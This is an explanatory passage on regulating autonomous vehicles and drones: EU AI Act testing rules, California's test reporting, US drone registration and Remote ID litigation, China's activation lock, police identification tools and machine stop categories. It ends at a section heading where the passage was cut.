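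Small firms and start-ups based in the EU get priority access and normally pay nothing to take part. California has no equivalent and charges $3,600 for a first test permit, whether the applicant has one car or ten.

The Act separately allows tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The company submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority and, unless national law says otherwise, may treat 30 days of silence as approval. A test can last six months and be extended once by another six. In most cases the people taking part must give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions suit software that ranks job applicants better than robots on the street, because pedestrians cannot realistically consent to each passing robot and nobody can reverse a collision.

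The real-world testing rules in the Act's 2024 text cover its list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing, but not AI built into regulated products. Cars and drones remain largely under their own EU safety laws. A company wanting to test a driverless car on a European road therefore still depends mainly on national schemes such as Germany's.

The Act as adopted gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the Act's main duties for high-risk systems and extend real-world testing to products such as machinery. The testing extension would matter more to robot makers because it could bring some of their machines under the testing rules.

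### What company test data can show

Regulators learned early in the trials that a human supervisor can fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, Uber's poor oversight of its test drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

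California's checks on drivers' records and training address part of this problem. They do less to prevent boredom, which grows as the software improves and the driver has less to do. The 2026 rules require companies to assess fatigue among remote drivers, but not among drivers seated in light test cars.

Regulators also learned that a poorly chosen statistic can mislead. For years California's best-known measure was the number of disengagements. A disengagement occurred when a car or its test driver ended self-driving mode because of a failure or for safety. Google's first report to the state listed 341 in about 424,000 miles. In 69 of them the driver had taken over for safety, and Google concluded from its own simulator that 13 of these would otherwise have ended in contact with another object. Outsiders could not check the simulator, and a company could improve its figures by choosing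 easier roads.

The 2026 rules replace this measure for test cars with monthly reports of system failures, hard braking, immobilisations and miles driven. Companies must report every failure that made a test driver take over, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. Companies still decide whether the system failed or the driver was being cautious. This reporting duty began 120 days after the rules took effect, so the department can have had only a few months of data by December.

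Hard braking is easier to define. A report is required whenever a car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The report must include what the car's software identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object", which should expose cars that brake for nothing. But the rule applies only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more. Many city streets have lower limits, so the data will miss emergency stops where pedestrians are most common.

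Meeting the mileage requirement is weak statistical evidence of safety. Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5% when *rn* ≈ 3, so a clean record over *n* miles shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 50,000 miles, that upper limit is roughly one crash per 17,000 miles.

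American drivers have a police-reported crash about once in half a million miles. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have more than a one-in-three chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. Deaths are rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers.

California considers more than mileage, but its rules set no maximum number of failures or collisions. They also don't require a company to complete its miles on the software version that will later drive the empty car. The monthly reports on failures, braking and immobilisations need not name the version, so readers may struggle to tell whether an update made the cars better or worse. The department can ask for the version after an incident.

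The safety case is meant to fill these gaps by explaining why the system should cope with dangers too rare to appear in testing. The department may ask outside experts to review it. The public can see less, because companies may black out confidential business information in the copies that can be disclosed.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the company, including police notices and credible complaints from the public, which the department can follow up. The department can also demand video and sensor data after a collision. These checks catch failures that somebody witnesses, but they cannot measure how often a car nearly hits someone on an otherwise empty street.

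Commercial fleets eventually drive far enough to support stronger safety claims. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The London Assembly committee was not convinced that such American results would carry over to London's roads, and Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, told it he questioned the companies' safety claims. Waymo's figure is also an average over all its driving, so it did not reveal that the cars would enter closed construction zones on freeways.

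## Drone registers, 2015 onwards

In 2015 the FAA had to deal with a far larger group than the few dozen companies that California's driverless-car rules cover. It expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones that year, about half in the last three months, and many of the buyers knew nothing about aviation rules. It had received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014, and the number of reports had more than doubled since February 2015. Some drones had flown close to major airports, and others had got in the way of aircraft fighting wildfires.

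Federal law already required owners to register an aircraft before flying it, but the only procedure was on paper and the FAA had never applied the requirement to hobbyists. In October 2015 the agency announced that hobbyists would have to register. It took advice from a task force and opened an online register on 21 December, in time for Christmas. The FAA skipped the usual consultation on a draft rule to save time, citing the surge in sales. Anyone aged 13 or over could register by giving a name, a postal address and an email address and paying $5 for three years, and a hobbyist's single fee covered all their drones. Commercial owners, who could use the online system from spring 2016, paid for each drone and also supplied its make, model and any serial number.

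The rule exempted drones of 250 grams or less. The task force had reached that figure by estimating how hard a drone would hit the ground after falling from 500 feet, how often small drones fail, and how many unprotected people might be underneath in a crowded city. For a 250-gram drone, it calculated 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour, or about one death every 21 million hours. The calculation left out collisions with aircraft because nobody had the data, although near misses were a main reason for the register.

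The FAA estimated that the online system would cost $56 million up to 2020, compared with $383 million if commercial owners kept registering on paper. The saving was probably much smaller, because the agency had assumed that more than 600,000 commercial drones would be sold in 2016 alone. *U.S.-Registered Drones Now Number 1 Million* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2018) reported only 122,000 drones registered for non-hobby use.

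Hobbyists signed up quickly. *More Drones Are Now Registered With the Government Than Airplanes* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the register had 325,000 names within seven weeks, more than the 320,000 piloted aircraft registered with the FAA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had already pointed out the main weakness, which was that nobody can read a small number on a drone in flight, so investigators could identify only the drones they recovered after a crash.

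### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court and argued the case himself. He relied on section 336 of a 2012 aviation law, under which the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The law defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft flown for recreation within sight of its operator.

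The court agreed with Taylor on 19 May 2017. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) found the statute simple to interpret. The registration requirement was plainly a rule, and it concerned model aircraft, since the FAA had copied its definition of "model aircraft" from section 336.

The FAA had argued first that it had made no new rule, because older statutes already required all aircraft to be registered and it had merely begun enforcing that requirement against hobbyists. Kavanaugh replied that the agency had created a new system, with fees, markings and possible prison sentences for people who previously had no dealings with it. The FAA also argued that the 2012 law was meant to improve aviation safety. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might well help with safety, but held that a general aim could not override an explicit ban, which Congress could repeal if it wished.

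The FAA's first defence was stronger than it appears in the court's short opinion. If a model aircraft is legally an aircraft, the old duty to register had always covered it, and hobbyists would still have to register on paper if the online system were struck down. The court replied mainly by citing the FAA's long practice of leaving hobbyists alone. It added in a footnote that the agency could still act against hobbyists who endangered other aircraft, but could not use that power to enforce an older registration duty.

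The judgment exempted hobby flyers from registration, but commercial owners still had to register. About 760,000 hobby flyers had registered by then, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*. Taylor lost a second challenge, to flight restrictions around Washington, because he had filed it after the 60-day deadline.

Congress restored the rule less than seven months later, through the annual defence authorisation act signed on 12 December 2017. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who took part in the litigation against the FAA, quotes the provision. The D.C. Circuit (2018), which had decided Taylor's case, acknowledged the change in a later judgment. In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336, the basis of Taylor's argument.

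### One number per owner or one per drone

An investigator can use an FAA commercial registration number to identify one aircraft and its owner, but a hobbyist's number identifies only a person, who may own several drones. If the hobbyist sold one and the buyer left the old number on it, the investigator will trace it to the seller.

Remote ID has narrowed this difference. Hobbyists still need only one registration, but the FAA now requires them to list every drone with built-in Remote ID by make, model and serial number. For an older drone with an add-on transmitter, they list only the transmitter, which they can move between drones.

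The European Union chose to register operators. Under Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, an operator must register to fly a drone that weighs 250 grams or more or could hit a person with more than 80 joules of energy. Operators must also register to fly a lighter drone if it has a camera or other sensor that can capture personal data, unless the drone is legally a toy. The operator registers once, in its home country, and puts the same registration number on all its drones. Only drones whose design needs certification, such as those built to carry people, must be registered individually.

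Britain also registers operators, but gives pilots a separate number. Since January 2026 an operator has needed an ID for any drone of 250 grams or more, or of 100 grams or more if it has a camera. Anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more needs a flyer ID, which requires passing a theory test. Only the operator's number goes on the drone, so investigators still have to ask the operator who was flying.

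| Scheme | What the number identifies | What an investigator may still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| US, hobby | The owner | Which of the owner's drones it was, if it has no built-in Remote ID |
| US, commercial | One drone and its owner | Who was flying |
| EU, most drones | The operator | Which drone it was, and who was flying |
| UK | The operator | Which drone it was, and who was flying |
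| China | One drone and its owner | Who was flying |

These differences hardly matter for a hobbyist with one drone, but they matter more for a delivery company with 200, because a European investigator who has only the operator's number must rely on the company's logs to identify the drone involved. If the logs are poor, the investigator may be unable to check whether the same drone had failed before.

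### China's lock on unregistered drones

China first required owners to register drones of 250 grams or more from 1 June 2017, under the *Regulations on Real-name Registration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* issued by the CAAC, its civil aviation regulator. Liang Feng, who heads a college institute for low-altitude technology in Shandong, told 李 and 岳 (2025, *管住无人机“任性飞”！两项新国标明年5月1日起实施*) that the system was static, with owners unable to change their details and the authorities doing little to follow them up.

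Under Chinese regulations in force since 1 January 2024, the maker gives each drone a unique product code and the owner registers the drone under a real name, according to *民用无人机监管系列（二）*, a law-firm commentary by 王, 孟 and colleagues (2023). Owners must cancel the registration when they sell or lose the drone. In *民用无人驾驶航空器生产管理若干规定（征求意见稿）*, a consultation draft of the production rules, the code consists of the maker's code, a model code and a serial number, and the maker files it with the industry ministry before the drone goes on sale. A separate mandatory standard for the code, GB 46860-2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

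Since 1 May 2026 a mandatory national standard, GB 46761-2025, has also prevented a new drone from flying until its owner registers it. The draft translation in Code of China's *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025) defines activation as the step that enables a drone to fly, and describes two versions of the process. The owner registers the drone with the aviation regulator and then starts activation on the drone's own system. In the first version, that system contacts the maker's server, which checks whether the drone's status in the government register is "normal", "cancelled" or "no record". The server activates the drone if the status is "normal". In the second version, the drone's system contacts the register directly.

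Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025) reported that the standard also requires drones to be unable to fly after deactivation. An owner who gives up a drone can therefore disable it, or release it for a new owner to register. But the steps above check the register only at activation, so if a seller skips the paperwork, the buyer may be able to keep flying under the seller's name.

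DJI, the largest drone maker, told software developers in its *China Compliance Sample* (2024) that aircraft bought and activated from 1 January 2024 could not take off normally in mainland China until they held their owner's registration details. The 2026 standard makes such a lock compulsory for every maker. Caixin Global's *China Mandates Real-Name Registration for Drones to Curb Illegal Flights* (2025) reports that owners of existing drones have 12 months from May 2026 to complete any extra registration.

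The standard does not cover police, customs and emergency drones. It also exempts slow, light toys without cameras, and model aircraft that a person steers continuously and that cannot hold their height and position automatically. Whether a drone counts as a toy depends on what it can do, so a maker can't avoid the standard by labelling a more capable drone as one.

### Who registers, and how good the records are

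China had 3.28 million registered drones in 2025, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026), a paper it presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The US total in November 2025 was 837,513, according to the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025). The FAA labels this figure "Total Drones Registered", but it combines 453,635 commercial registrations, each for one aircraft, with 371,334 hobbyists, who may each have several, and 12,544 paper registrations. European registers mostly count operators, so even a complete EU total would not show how many drones there are.

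Older American totals are less reliable. Rupprecht (2021), in *American drone registration decline*, noticed that the FAA's published numbers had suddenly fallen by more than half. He concluded that the agency had been counting every registration ever made, including expired ones, and had switched to counting only current ones in February 2021. He had opposed the FAA in the hobbyists' lawsuit, but the agency's later figures support him on the size of the gap between all registrations and current ones. By the end of 2025, hobbyists had made more than 1.66 million registrations, of which only about a fifth were still valid.

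The FAA's current counts also differ. In its 2026 forecast of the drone market, the FAA counted 424,516 active commercial drones and 323,079 active hobbyists at the end of 2025. The combined total is about 77,000 lower than its website showed for the same two groups in November. In the forecast, the commercial register grows by almost 2,000 aircraft a month and the hobby register shrinks by about 2,900 people a month, so a month's changes cannot explain the gap. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of an active registration.

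The number of owners who never register is harder to establish. In the first seven weeks, 325,000 people signed up, while expected sales were 1.6 million drones. These figures cannot be compared directly because some buyers had several drones and some drones were light enough to be exempt. Import figures are no more reliable as a guide. The FAA reports about 42,000 imported small drones for 2025 in one passage and 85,500 in another, and both figures are lower than the roughly 126,000 new registrations that commercial owners alone made that year.

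The FAA also surveys drone owners every year. Almost 70,000 people answered the 2025 survey, but the agency drew all of them from its registers, so the results don't cover people who never registered. The FAA used the answers to estimate that registered hobbyists flew 1.59 million drones in 2025, although multiplying its reported averages by its own count of hobbyists gives only about 0.96 million. Both figures are far above the number of hobbyists on the register, which shows how far registration lags behind ownership. Another 885,000 or so drones were too light to need registration if flown only for fun.

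The survey also casts some doubt on the records' accuracy, because more than a quarter of the people on the commercial register had flown only for recreation that year. The FAA removed about 4,000 entries from a related database of licensed drone pilots after finding duplicates and mistakes at renewal. No comparable check shows how many addresses on the aircraft registers are out of date, and an old address can stop an investigator from tracing a drone's owner as easily as a missing registration can.

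### How many harmful drones could be traced

Suppose that 70% of the drones that cause harm are registered, that investigators can read the number on 60% of those, and that 90% of the matching records are correct. The share they can trace to a responsible person is then

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.378, or about 38%.

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them, but the calculation still shows which improvement would help most. The result would rise to 42% if the records were perfect, 54% if every owner registered, and 63% if investigators could read every number. That last gain is the case for having drones broadcast their identity, and it supports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's early objection.

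A single average also hides the difference between careless and malicious owners. If three quarters of harmful drones belong to careless owners, 90% of whom register, and a quarter to malicious owners, 10% of whom register, the overall registration rate is still 70%. Malicious owners may also scratch off numbers or give false details, so investigators might be able to read the numbers on only 30% of their registered drones, and only 40% of the matching records might be correct. If the corresponding figures for careless owners are 61% and 91%, investigators can still trace 38% of owners overall, but that includes half of the careless owners and only about 1% of the malicious ones.

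Registration can also help prevent careless flying. The FAA wanted it partly to teach new owners the rules, and someone who flies near an airport out of ignorance may stop after reading them. Teaching the rules doesn't help with someone who intends to fly there, and that person has a good reason not to register.

China's lock should get owners to register who would otherwise forget or not bother. It is less likely to stop people who are willing to tamper with the drone. 李 and 岳 reported that Beijing police dealt with 51 cases of illegal drone flying and penalised 49 people between August and mid-October 2025, but those figures cover only flights the police found out about. Shanghai police had broken up five services that year that altered drones' software to remove height limits and no-fly zones. Similar tampering might also get round the registration check.

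## Location broadcasting by drones, 2019 onwards

Registering drones did not solve the problem that nobody can read their registration numbers in flight. Los Angeles International Airport had logged 205 reports of nearby drones since April 2016 but had identified and reached the operator only once, according to the airport authority's chief executive, whose figures Defense Daily cited in its coverage of the FAA's proposed remedy.

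In 2016, Congress told the FAA to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators from a distance. The FAA's proposal, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), drew about 53,000 comments, many from hobbyists. The final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), kept the proposed duty to broadcast by radio but dropped the duty to report flights over the internet. Manufacturers had to build the broadcasting equipment into most new drones from 16 September 2022, and pilots had to comply a year later.

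### What a drone transmits

The contents of the message depend on whether the manufacturer built the equipment into the drone or the owner added a separate transmitter, which the FAA calls a broadcast module.

| Field | Built-in equipment | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The drone's serial number or a session ID | The module's serial number |
| Drone's position and movement | Latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity | The same |
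| Pilot's position | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the controller, throughout the flight | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the take-off point |
| Time | A time mark | The same |
| Emergency status | A warning of, for example, a low battery or a downed aircraft | Not required |

A drone that broadcasts its serial number sends the same one on every flight, so a neighbour who writes it down could recognise the drone next time, but could not look up who owns it. A session ID is an alternative to the serial number, meant to give the pilot more privacy. It was still only a future option according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

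The FAA expected manufacturers to use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require radio frequencies that personal wireless devices can use without an individual licence. They also require an open message format, and error correction so that a receiver can repair a slightly garbled message. The drone must send its message at least once a second.

Piloted aircraft already had a system for reporting their positions, called ADS-B, but the FAA barred most drones from transmitting on it. The agency feared that large numbers of drones would saturate the frequencies and prevent ground stations from tracking piloted aircraft. It therefore needed a separate signal for drones.

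Anyone within range can read that signal with a phone and a downloadable app, Judge Pillard wrote in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), the judgment that upheld the rule. The FAA described the range only as "limited proximity". Tyler Brennan, the drone retailer who brought the case, calculated it at about a mile around the drone. He had no reason to underestimate it, because he was arguing that the signal enabled surveillance. Buildings would shorten the range.

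The duty to broadcast depends on registration, so a drone of 250 grams or less flown as a hobby does not have to broadcast. The same drone must broadcast if its owner flies it under rules that require registration, such as the FAA's general rules for commercial flights, according to the FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021). Flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure are exempt.

### One flight, from take-off to a police query

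If a police officer at an American city stadium notices an estate agent's drone photographing a nearby house, the officer has little time before it lands. In an FAA survey of more than 15,400 drone operators, which the court cited, recreational pilots averaged seven flights and 94 minutes in the air a month, or about 13 minutes a flight.

The drone starts broadcasting at take-off. If the officer's phone is in range and has a suitable app, it shows the drone's serial number and the positions of the drone and its controller. The officer can then walk over to the estate agent, ask for proof of registration and explain any local restriction, all without access to the register. While the drone is in the air, the pilot's location is more useful than the serial number.

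To get a name and address, the police must match the serial number to the FAA's non-public register. Since early 2026, authorised users have been able to do this with DiSCVR, an FAA search tool reached through a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) website. They enter the serial number, and DiSCVR returns any matching registration and flight permissions. According to FAA guidance, most police still have to ask someone else to run the search, either a fusion centre (a regional office where police and federal agencies share intelligence) or one of the FAA's law enforcement agents.

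DiSCVR does not pick up drone signals, so somebody near the drone has to receive the number first. The FAA warns that a search with no result doesn't prove an offence, since some drones do not need registration. DiSCVR is mainly used to rule out pilots who have followed the rules.

The broadcast stops when the estate agent lands and switches the drone off. The FAA said in 2021 that it had no plans to collect or keep the signals, so an officer who arrives an hour later has no official record of the flight, though somebody nearby may have recorded the broadcast. Signals can also be absent or false, and *TBRD* (2025) points out that the American rule does not require any means of authenticating the messages.

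### Broadcast or network

The 2019 proposal had two classes of equipment. A "standard" drone would have broadcast its details by radio and also sent them over the internet to a private company, which the FAA called a Remote ID service supplier. A "limited" drone would have used only the internet. The companies would have stored the flight data so that the FAA could consult it later.

After reading the comments, the FAA dropped the internet requirement and admitted that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties. *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules* (Reichmann, 2021) lists the FAA's reasons as security, privacy, connectivity and regulatory problems. Limited drones could identify themselves only through the internet, so the FAA dropped that class too and allowed add-on modules instead.

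| | Radio broadcast | Network reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who can follow the flight | Anyone with a receiver near the drone | Potentially anyone online, at any distance |
| What it depends on | A receiver within range | An internet connection where the drone flies |
| Record of past flights | None, unless someone in range makes one | Logs held by a private company, under the 2019 proposal |
| What the operator must supply | A transmitter | A transmitter and a data connection |

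A farmer inspecting crops outside mobile coverage can comply with a broadcast rule but might have been unable to fly a drone there under a network rule. Broadcast was also cheaper. The FAA's estimate of the rule's net cost fell by about 60% between the two versions, partly because of the modules. However, the FAA gave up any view of flights where nobody has a receiver.

The effect on privacy is harder to judge. Dropping network reporting removed the central store of flight records, the part of the proposal most open to government misuse. But a broadcast shows the pilot's position to anyone in range, and the FAA cannot check who is looking. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, opposed the final rule because it left out network reporting, and supporters of network reporting argued that leaving it out created other privacy problems. For example, a neighbour with a receiver could follow a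 company's delivery drones and work out who gets parcels.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) took nearly the opposite position. According to its *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021), the group had urged the FAA to give the public real-time access to every drone's identity. It had argued since 2015 that drones should broadcast information to the public. A person whose garden a drone is filming has a privacy interest too, and broadcasting lets that person locate the pilot without asking the police.

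The FAA's choice suited police work better than air traffic management. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 60 miles per hour, would collide about 30 seconds after picking up each other's signals if the range were one mile, as Brennan estimated. That might be enough time to swerve, but a delivery company planning routes across a city needs to know about traffic much further away. Commercial drone companies told GAO that broadcast signals could not supply the real-time, networked data they needed.

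The FAA had expected industry to build network reporting voluntarily, in addition to the compulsory broadcast. Representatives of a commercial drone group told GAO that companies were generally unwilling to do so, partly because the signals might interfere with each other. A company that built such a system alone would also see only its own drones, so it would gain little until its competitors joined.

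GAO recommended in June 2024 that the FAA find a way to provide networked data. The recommendation was still open in May 2026, when the FAA told GAO that Part 108, the unfinished rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight, would resolve the issue. Under the proposed rule, operators could either use an approved outside company for traffic data or get approval to run their own automated service, according to NBAA (2025), an American business aviation association. They would not have to join a shared commercial network. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that FAA planning still needed to address how drones would communicate with and avoid other aircraft.

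Mobile coverage at the heights where drones fly also remains uncertain. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) describes a Federal Communications Commission waiver that lets the Department of Transportation test mobile networks for drone use nationwide until October 2029. Mobile companies generally build their networks for people on the ground, so a phone coverage map may be a poor guide to the signal at 300 feet.

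### Older drones and approved flying sites

The 2019 proposal would have confined a large number of drones built without Remote ID to special sites. Owners can instead attach a module to such a drone and fly it almost anywhere the ordinary rules allow.

The pilot of a drone with a module must be able to see the drone throughout the flight. This partly makes up for the missing controller position, because a pilot who has walked away from the take-off point must still be close enough to watch the drone. A small delivery business therefore cannot convert an old drone for long-distance work by adding a module. It needs a drone with built-in equipment as well as permission for the flights.

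Owners who don't want to add a broadcast module to their drones must fly them in FAA-recognised areas, where drones don't have to broadcast. Only educational institutions and FAA-recognised community organisations, such as model aircraft clubs, can apply to have a site approved, so a photographer cannot register a back garden or a client's land. The sites mainly protect model flying and teaching, which makes sense because people at a club's field usually know who is flying.

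Home-built drones are exempt from the manufacturing requirements, so a hobbyist does not have to build a transmitter into one. But the hobbyist generally still needs a broadcast module to fly it outside an approved site.

The FAA had to relax the timetable, first delaying strict enforcement against manufacturers until December 2022. In September 2023, days before pilots had to comply, it conceded that many would find compliance "difficult or impossible" and said it might overlook violations until 16 March 2024. A pilot could therefore fly without a signal and escape a penalty more than three years after the FAA published the rule. The delay limits what early studies can show about Remote ID.

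### The RaceDayQuads case

Brennan, an Air Force pilot and drone enthusiast, owned RaceDayQuads, an online drone shop with more than 40,000 customers a year. He and the company asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the whole rule. Jonathan Rupprecht, who also tracked the FAA's registration totals, argued their case.

Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for genuine safety and security purposes. But he objected that the rule created constant location tracking without a warrant, in breach of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. He pointed out that some people fly drones close to the ground in private gardens, hidden by fences and trees. He also relied on recent Supreme Court decisions that had restricted electronic tracking.

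Brennan asked the court to strike down the entire rule, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application. Examples of possible abuse were not enough. Pillard rejected the challenge for a three-judge panel on 29 July 2022. She wrote that drone pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a drone's location during a flight, because they usually fly in the open where others can see the aircraft.

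The court still had to deal with the Supreme Court's warning that surveillance can be unlawful even in public places. Pillard distinguished Remote ID from that kind of surveillance in three ways:

- The rule makes people install a transmitter but does not direct the police to monitor it. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, equipment that could track someone creates only the potential for an invasion of privacy.
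- Drone flights are short and the signal is local. In the cases Brennan cited, police had obtained days of a suspect's mobile phone locations or followed a car by GPS for 28 days.
- The broadcast does not name the pilot. Only the FAA could match the serial number to the owner's details, and it could use them only for purposes connected with airspace safety and security.

Brennan also challenged how the FAA made the rule. He objected, for example, to private discussions between the agency and an industry group. The court found that these had no material effect on the outcome. The group had advised on network reporting, which the FAA then dropped. He also argued that the public had no fair chance to comment on modules, but the court held that the modules followed logically from the proposal.

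Under the judgment, a pilot could still sue over a particular use of Remote ID, such as continuous tracking or a broadcast that revealed someone operating a drone from inside a home. Brennan could not bring such a claim because he had not shown that either had happened to him or was about to.

The court's answer on access to names is weaker now because the FAA has removed a limit on which the court relied. The FAA's earlier privacy notice required any sharing of registration details to be connected with FAA enforcement. In September 2023 the FAA changed the notice so that it could share those details with any government agency investigating a possible breach of a law the agency enforces. The court had said that the FAA would have to change the notice publicly before sharing more widely, and the FAA met that requirement by publishing the new text a month before it took effect.

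Local tracking may also become easier. Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a federal rule, effective from 1 July 2026, that lets state and local police detect and track drones once their officers complete an online course. If receivers can pick up a drone's signal from a mile away, each can cover about 2.6 square miles in a pattern without gaps. A city of 300 square miles, about the size of New York, would need roughly 115 receivers. Buildings would increase that number, but a large police department could still install enough.

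If a city kept months of recordings from such a network and matched them to named owners, this would be closer to the surveillance in the Supreme Court cases than anything Brennan could show in 2022. A pilot who could prove this would have a stronger case than Brennan did, although the 2021 rule does not authorise storing flight data for later police searches and the 2026 rule includes privacy safeguards.

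The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so the judgment does little to protect a pilot who fears that an angry stranger will use the signal to find them. A working session ID would not help much either, because it hides the serial number but not the controller's position. To protect the pilot, the FAA would have to restrict the controller's position to authorised receivers, and the public would then lose the direct access that the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted.

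### What police have done with the signal

GAO conducted the main early study of police use of Remote ID between July 2022 and June 2024. Its auditors reviewed FAA documents and interviewed federal officials and representatives of 23 law enforcement and drone groups. The sample was not representative, because GAO chose many of the groups for their service on FAA advisory committees. Committee members probably knew more about drones than most, so GAO may have underestimated how unfamiliar Remote ID was to ordinary police forces.

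State, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. One local agency told GAO that it could benefit from the system but did not know how to use it in practice. The FAA had given police a handbook and videos on responding to drone incidents, but these did not explain Remote ID. A large city police department had expected direct access to owners' details once the rule took effect, but found that it had none.

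Police had to send each serial number to one of the FAA's law enforcement agents. The FAA had only 25 of these agents nationwide in January 2024, and they also worked on drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours, while the average recreational flight lasted less than 15 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this said the wait would significantly delay their response. The FAA was also giving about 6,000 safety inspectors and technicians access to the register, but police would still not have received answers in real time.

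These findings concern access to names more than the radio signal. An officer with a working receiver could have found the pilot on a map. But DHS officials told GAO they did not know whether enough sensors would be available to pick up the signals, and a police force that had never heard of Remote ID was unlikely to have bought one.

The problem became more visible in late 2024, when people across the north-eastern United States reported mysterious drones. The Fox News article *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* reported that local police still could not search the register themselves. Faster searches would have helped only if the object was a drone and somebody had picked up its number.

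The FAA had DiSCVR ready by January 2026. It offers police a much faster search, but access has spread slowly. Zoldi reports in *DiSCVR* that it was active at 25 of the country's 78 fusion centres in March 2026. GAO found that the Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data. This is odd because the department includes the FBI, which local police may call in when they find a suspicious drone.

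GAO has since closed its recommendations on police training and on a plan for the search tool. It closed the training recommendation based on a presentation and demonstration that the FAA gave at a public safety conference in March 2026. The event shows that the FAA now has material to offer, but not how many officers have learned to use it. The recommendation that DHS plan its own Remote ID app for police remained open. DHS had expected to finish the work by the end of August 2025, but it had not yet answered an inquiry GAO sent in January 2026.

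Zoldi describes a case in which campus police saw a suspicious drone over a university, used DiSCVR to find the operator's details and telephoned him at home. He had FAA permission for a mapping flight, so they closed the matter without sending anyone to see him. This benefits an operator with one drone, because a phone call is less disruptive than having a job interrupted. The case shows that police can quickly clear a cooperative operator, but because this one had registered his drone and obtained permission, it does not show how well they can find someone who is hiding.

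Police sometimes identify drone pilots without the Remote ID signal. In 2019, before Remote ID existed, they identified a juvenile as the pilot of a drone that flew over a baseball game at Boston's Fenway Park. An identification after 2023 therefore counts in favour of the system only if the signal or the search tool contributed to it.

The largest published figure comes from the Transportation Security Administration, which protects American airports and had made roughly 10,000 searches by March 2026. It reported that checks which used to take hours or days now took minutes to hours. Zoldi based her article on a conference for public safety drone users and quoted a former FAA official who had helped create the tool, so her account is likely to be favourable. The number of searches can't be fairly compared with Los Angeles airport's one success in 205 reports without knowing how many drones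 were reported, how many of them gave a readable signal, and how often officers then reached the pilot.

The FAA has also tried to speed up the penalties that follow identification. In April 2026 it announced DETER, a programme that lets police notify the agency of drone violations in real time. Eligible first-time offenders can accept a reduced fine or a certificate suspension if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal. The FAA limits the programme to less serious violations and to selected places and periods. The 2026 football World Cup was among the first events covered.

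## Duties to stop a machine, and what stopping does, 2023 onwards

A police officer who finds a drone's pilot can ask them to land, but a driverless car or a humanoid robot may have nobody nearby to ask. Regulators have therefore begun to require a way of stopping the machine itself. How much safety this adds depends on what the machine does when it stops.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, numbered 0 to 2. In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately cuts power to the motors. In a category 1 stop, it cuts power only after the motors have brought the machine to rest. In a category 2 stop, the machine comes to rest under control and the motors stay powered.

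The standard allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine whose motors still have power could start moving again. This suits a saw or a conveyor belt, which is usually safest without power, but not every machine that moves around.

| Machine | Cut power at once | Controlled stop, then power off | Stop with power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled delivery robot | Stops where it is, if its brakes work without power | Moves to the side of the pavement and parks | Waits, but a fault could set it moving again |
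| Drone in flight | Falls | Lands, then switches off its motors | Hovers until its battery runs low |
| Car in traffic | Comes to rest in a live lane | Pulls over and parks | Waits, and can still move for an ambulance |
| Balancing humanoid | Collapses or topples | Sits or kneels, then switches off | Stands, making small movements to keep its balance |

A simple stop button therefore works well on a delivery robot and badly on a drone. The right choice for a car depends on its surroundings. If it stops in its lane, another vehicle may hit it, but if it pulls over, it has to detect what is beside and underneath it.

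### Robots that need power to stay upright

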